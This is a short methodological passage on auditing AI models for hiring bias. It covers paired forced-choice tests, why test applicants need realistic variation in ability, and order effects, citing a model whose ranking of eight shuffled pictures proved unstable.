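A paired test is appropriate when a model will be used to make paired choices, for example when an employer uses it to choose between two applicants. The selection frequency then measures how often each kind of applicant would be chosen. The forced choice still magnifies a small preference, but the employer's system does too, so the test doesn't exaggerate the effect on applicants.

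Such a test should then use realistic applicants. In the first example, the two cooks were identical except for gender, and a judge who preferred men by 0.2 points, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each score, chose the man 92% of the time. If applicants also differ in ability, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the same judge will choose the man in about 56% of random pairs of a man and a woman, because differences in ability usually outweigh the preference. Men would still get 5,600 of every 10,000 jobs, but a test with matched pairs would make the effect look far larger than it is.

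A test should also show the model as many candidates as it will compare in actual use. When Chang and colleagues showed Qwen3-VL-8B eight pictures at once and reshuffled them, its first choice changed in 62.5% of cases. A test with two people may therefore poorly predict how a system ranks eight.

In an experiment on comparison, researchers should cancel out the order effect by swapping the order in which people are presented. But when they audit a real system, they should keep the order the employer uses, because swapping it would hide any disadvantage to the people whom the system usually lists last.
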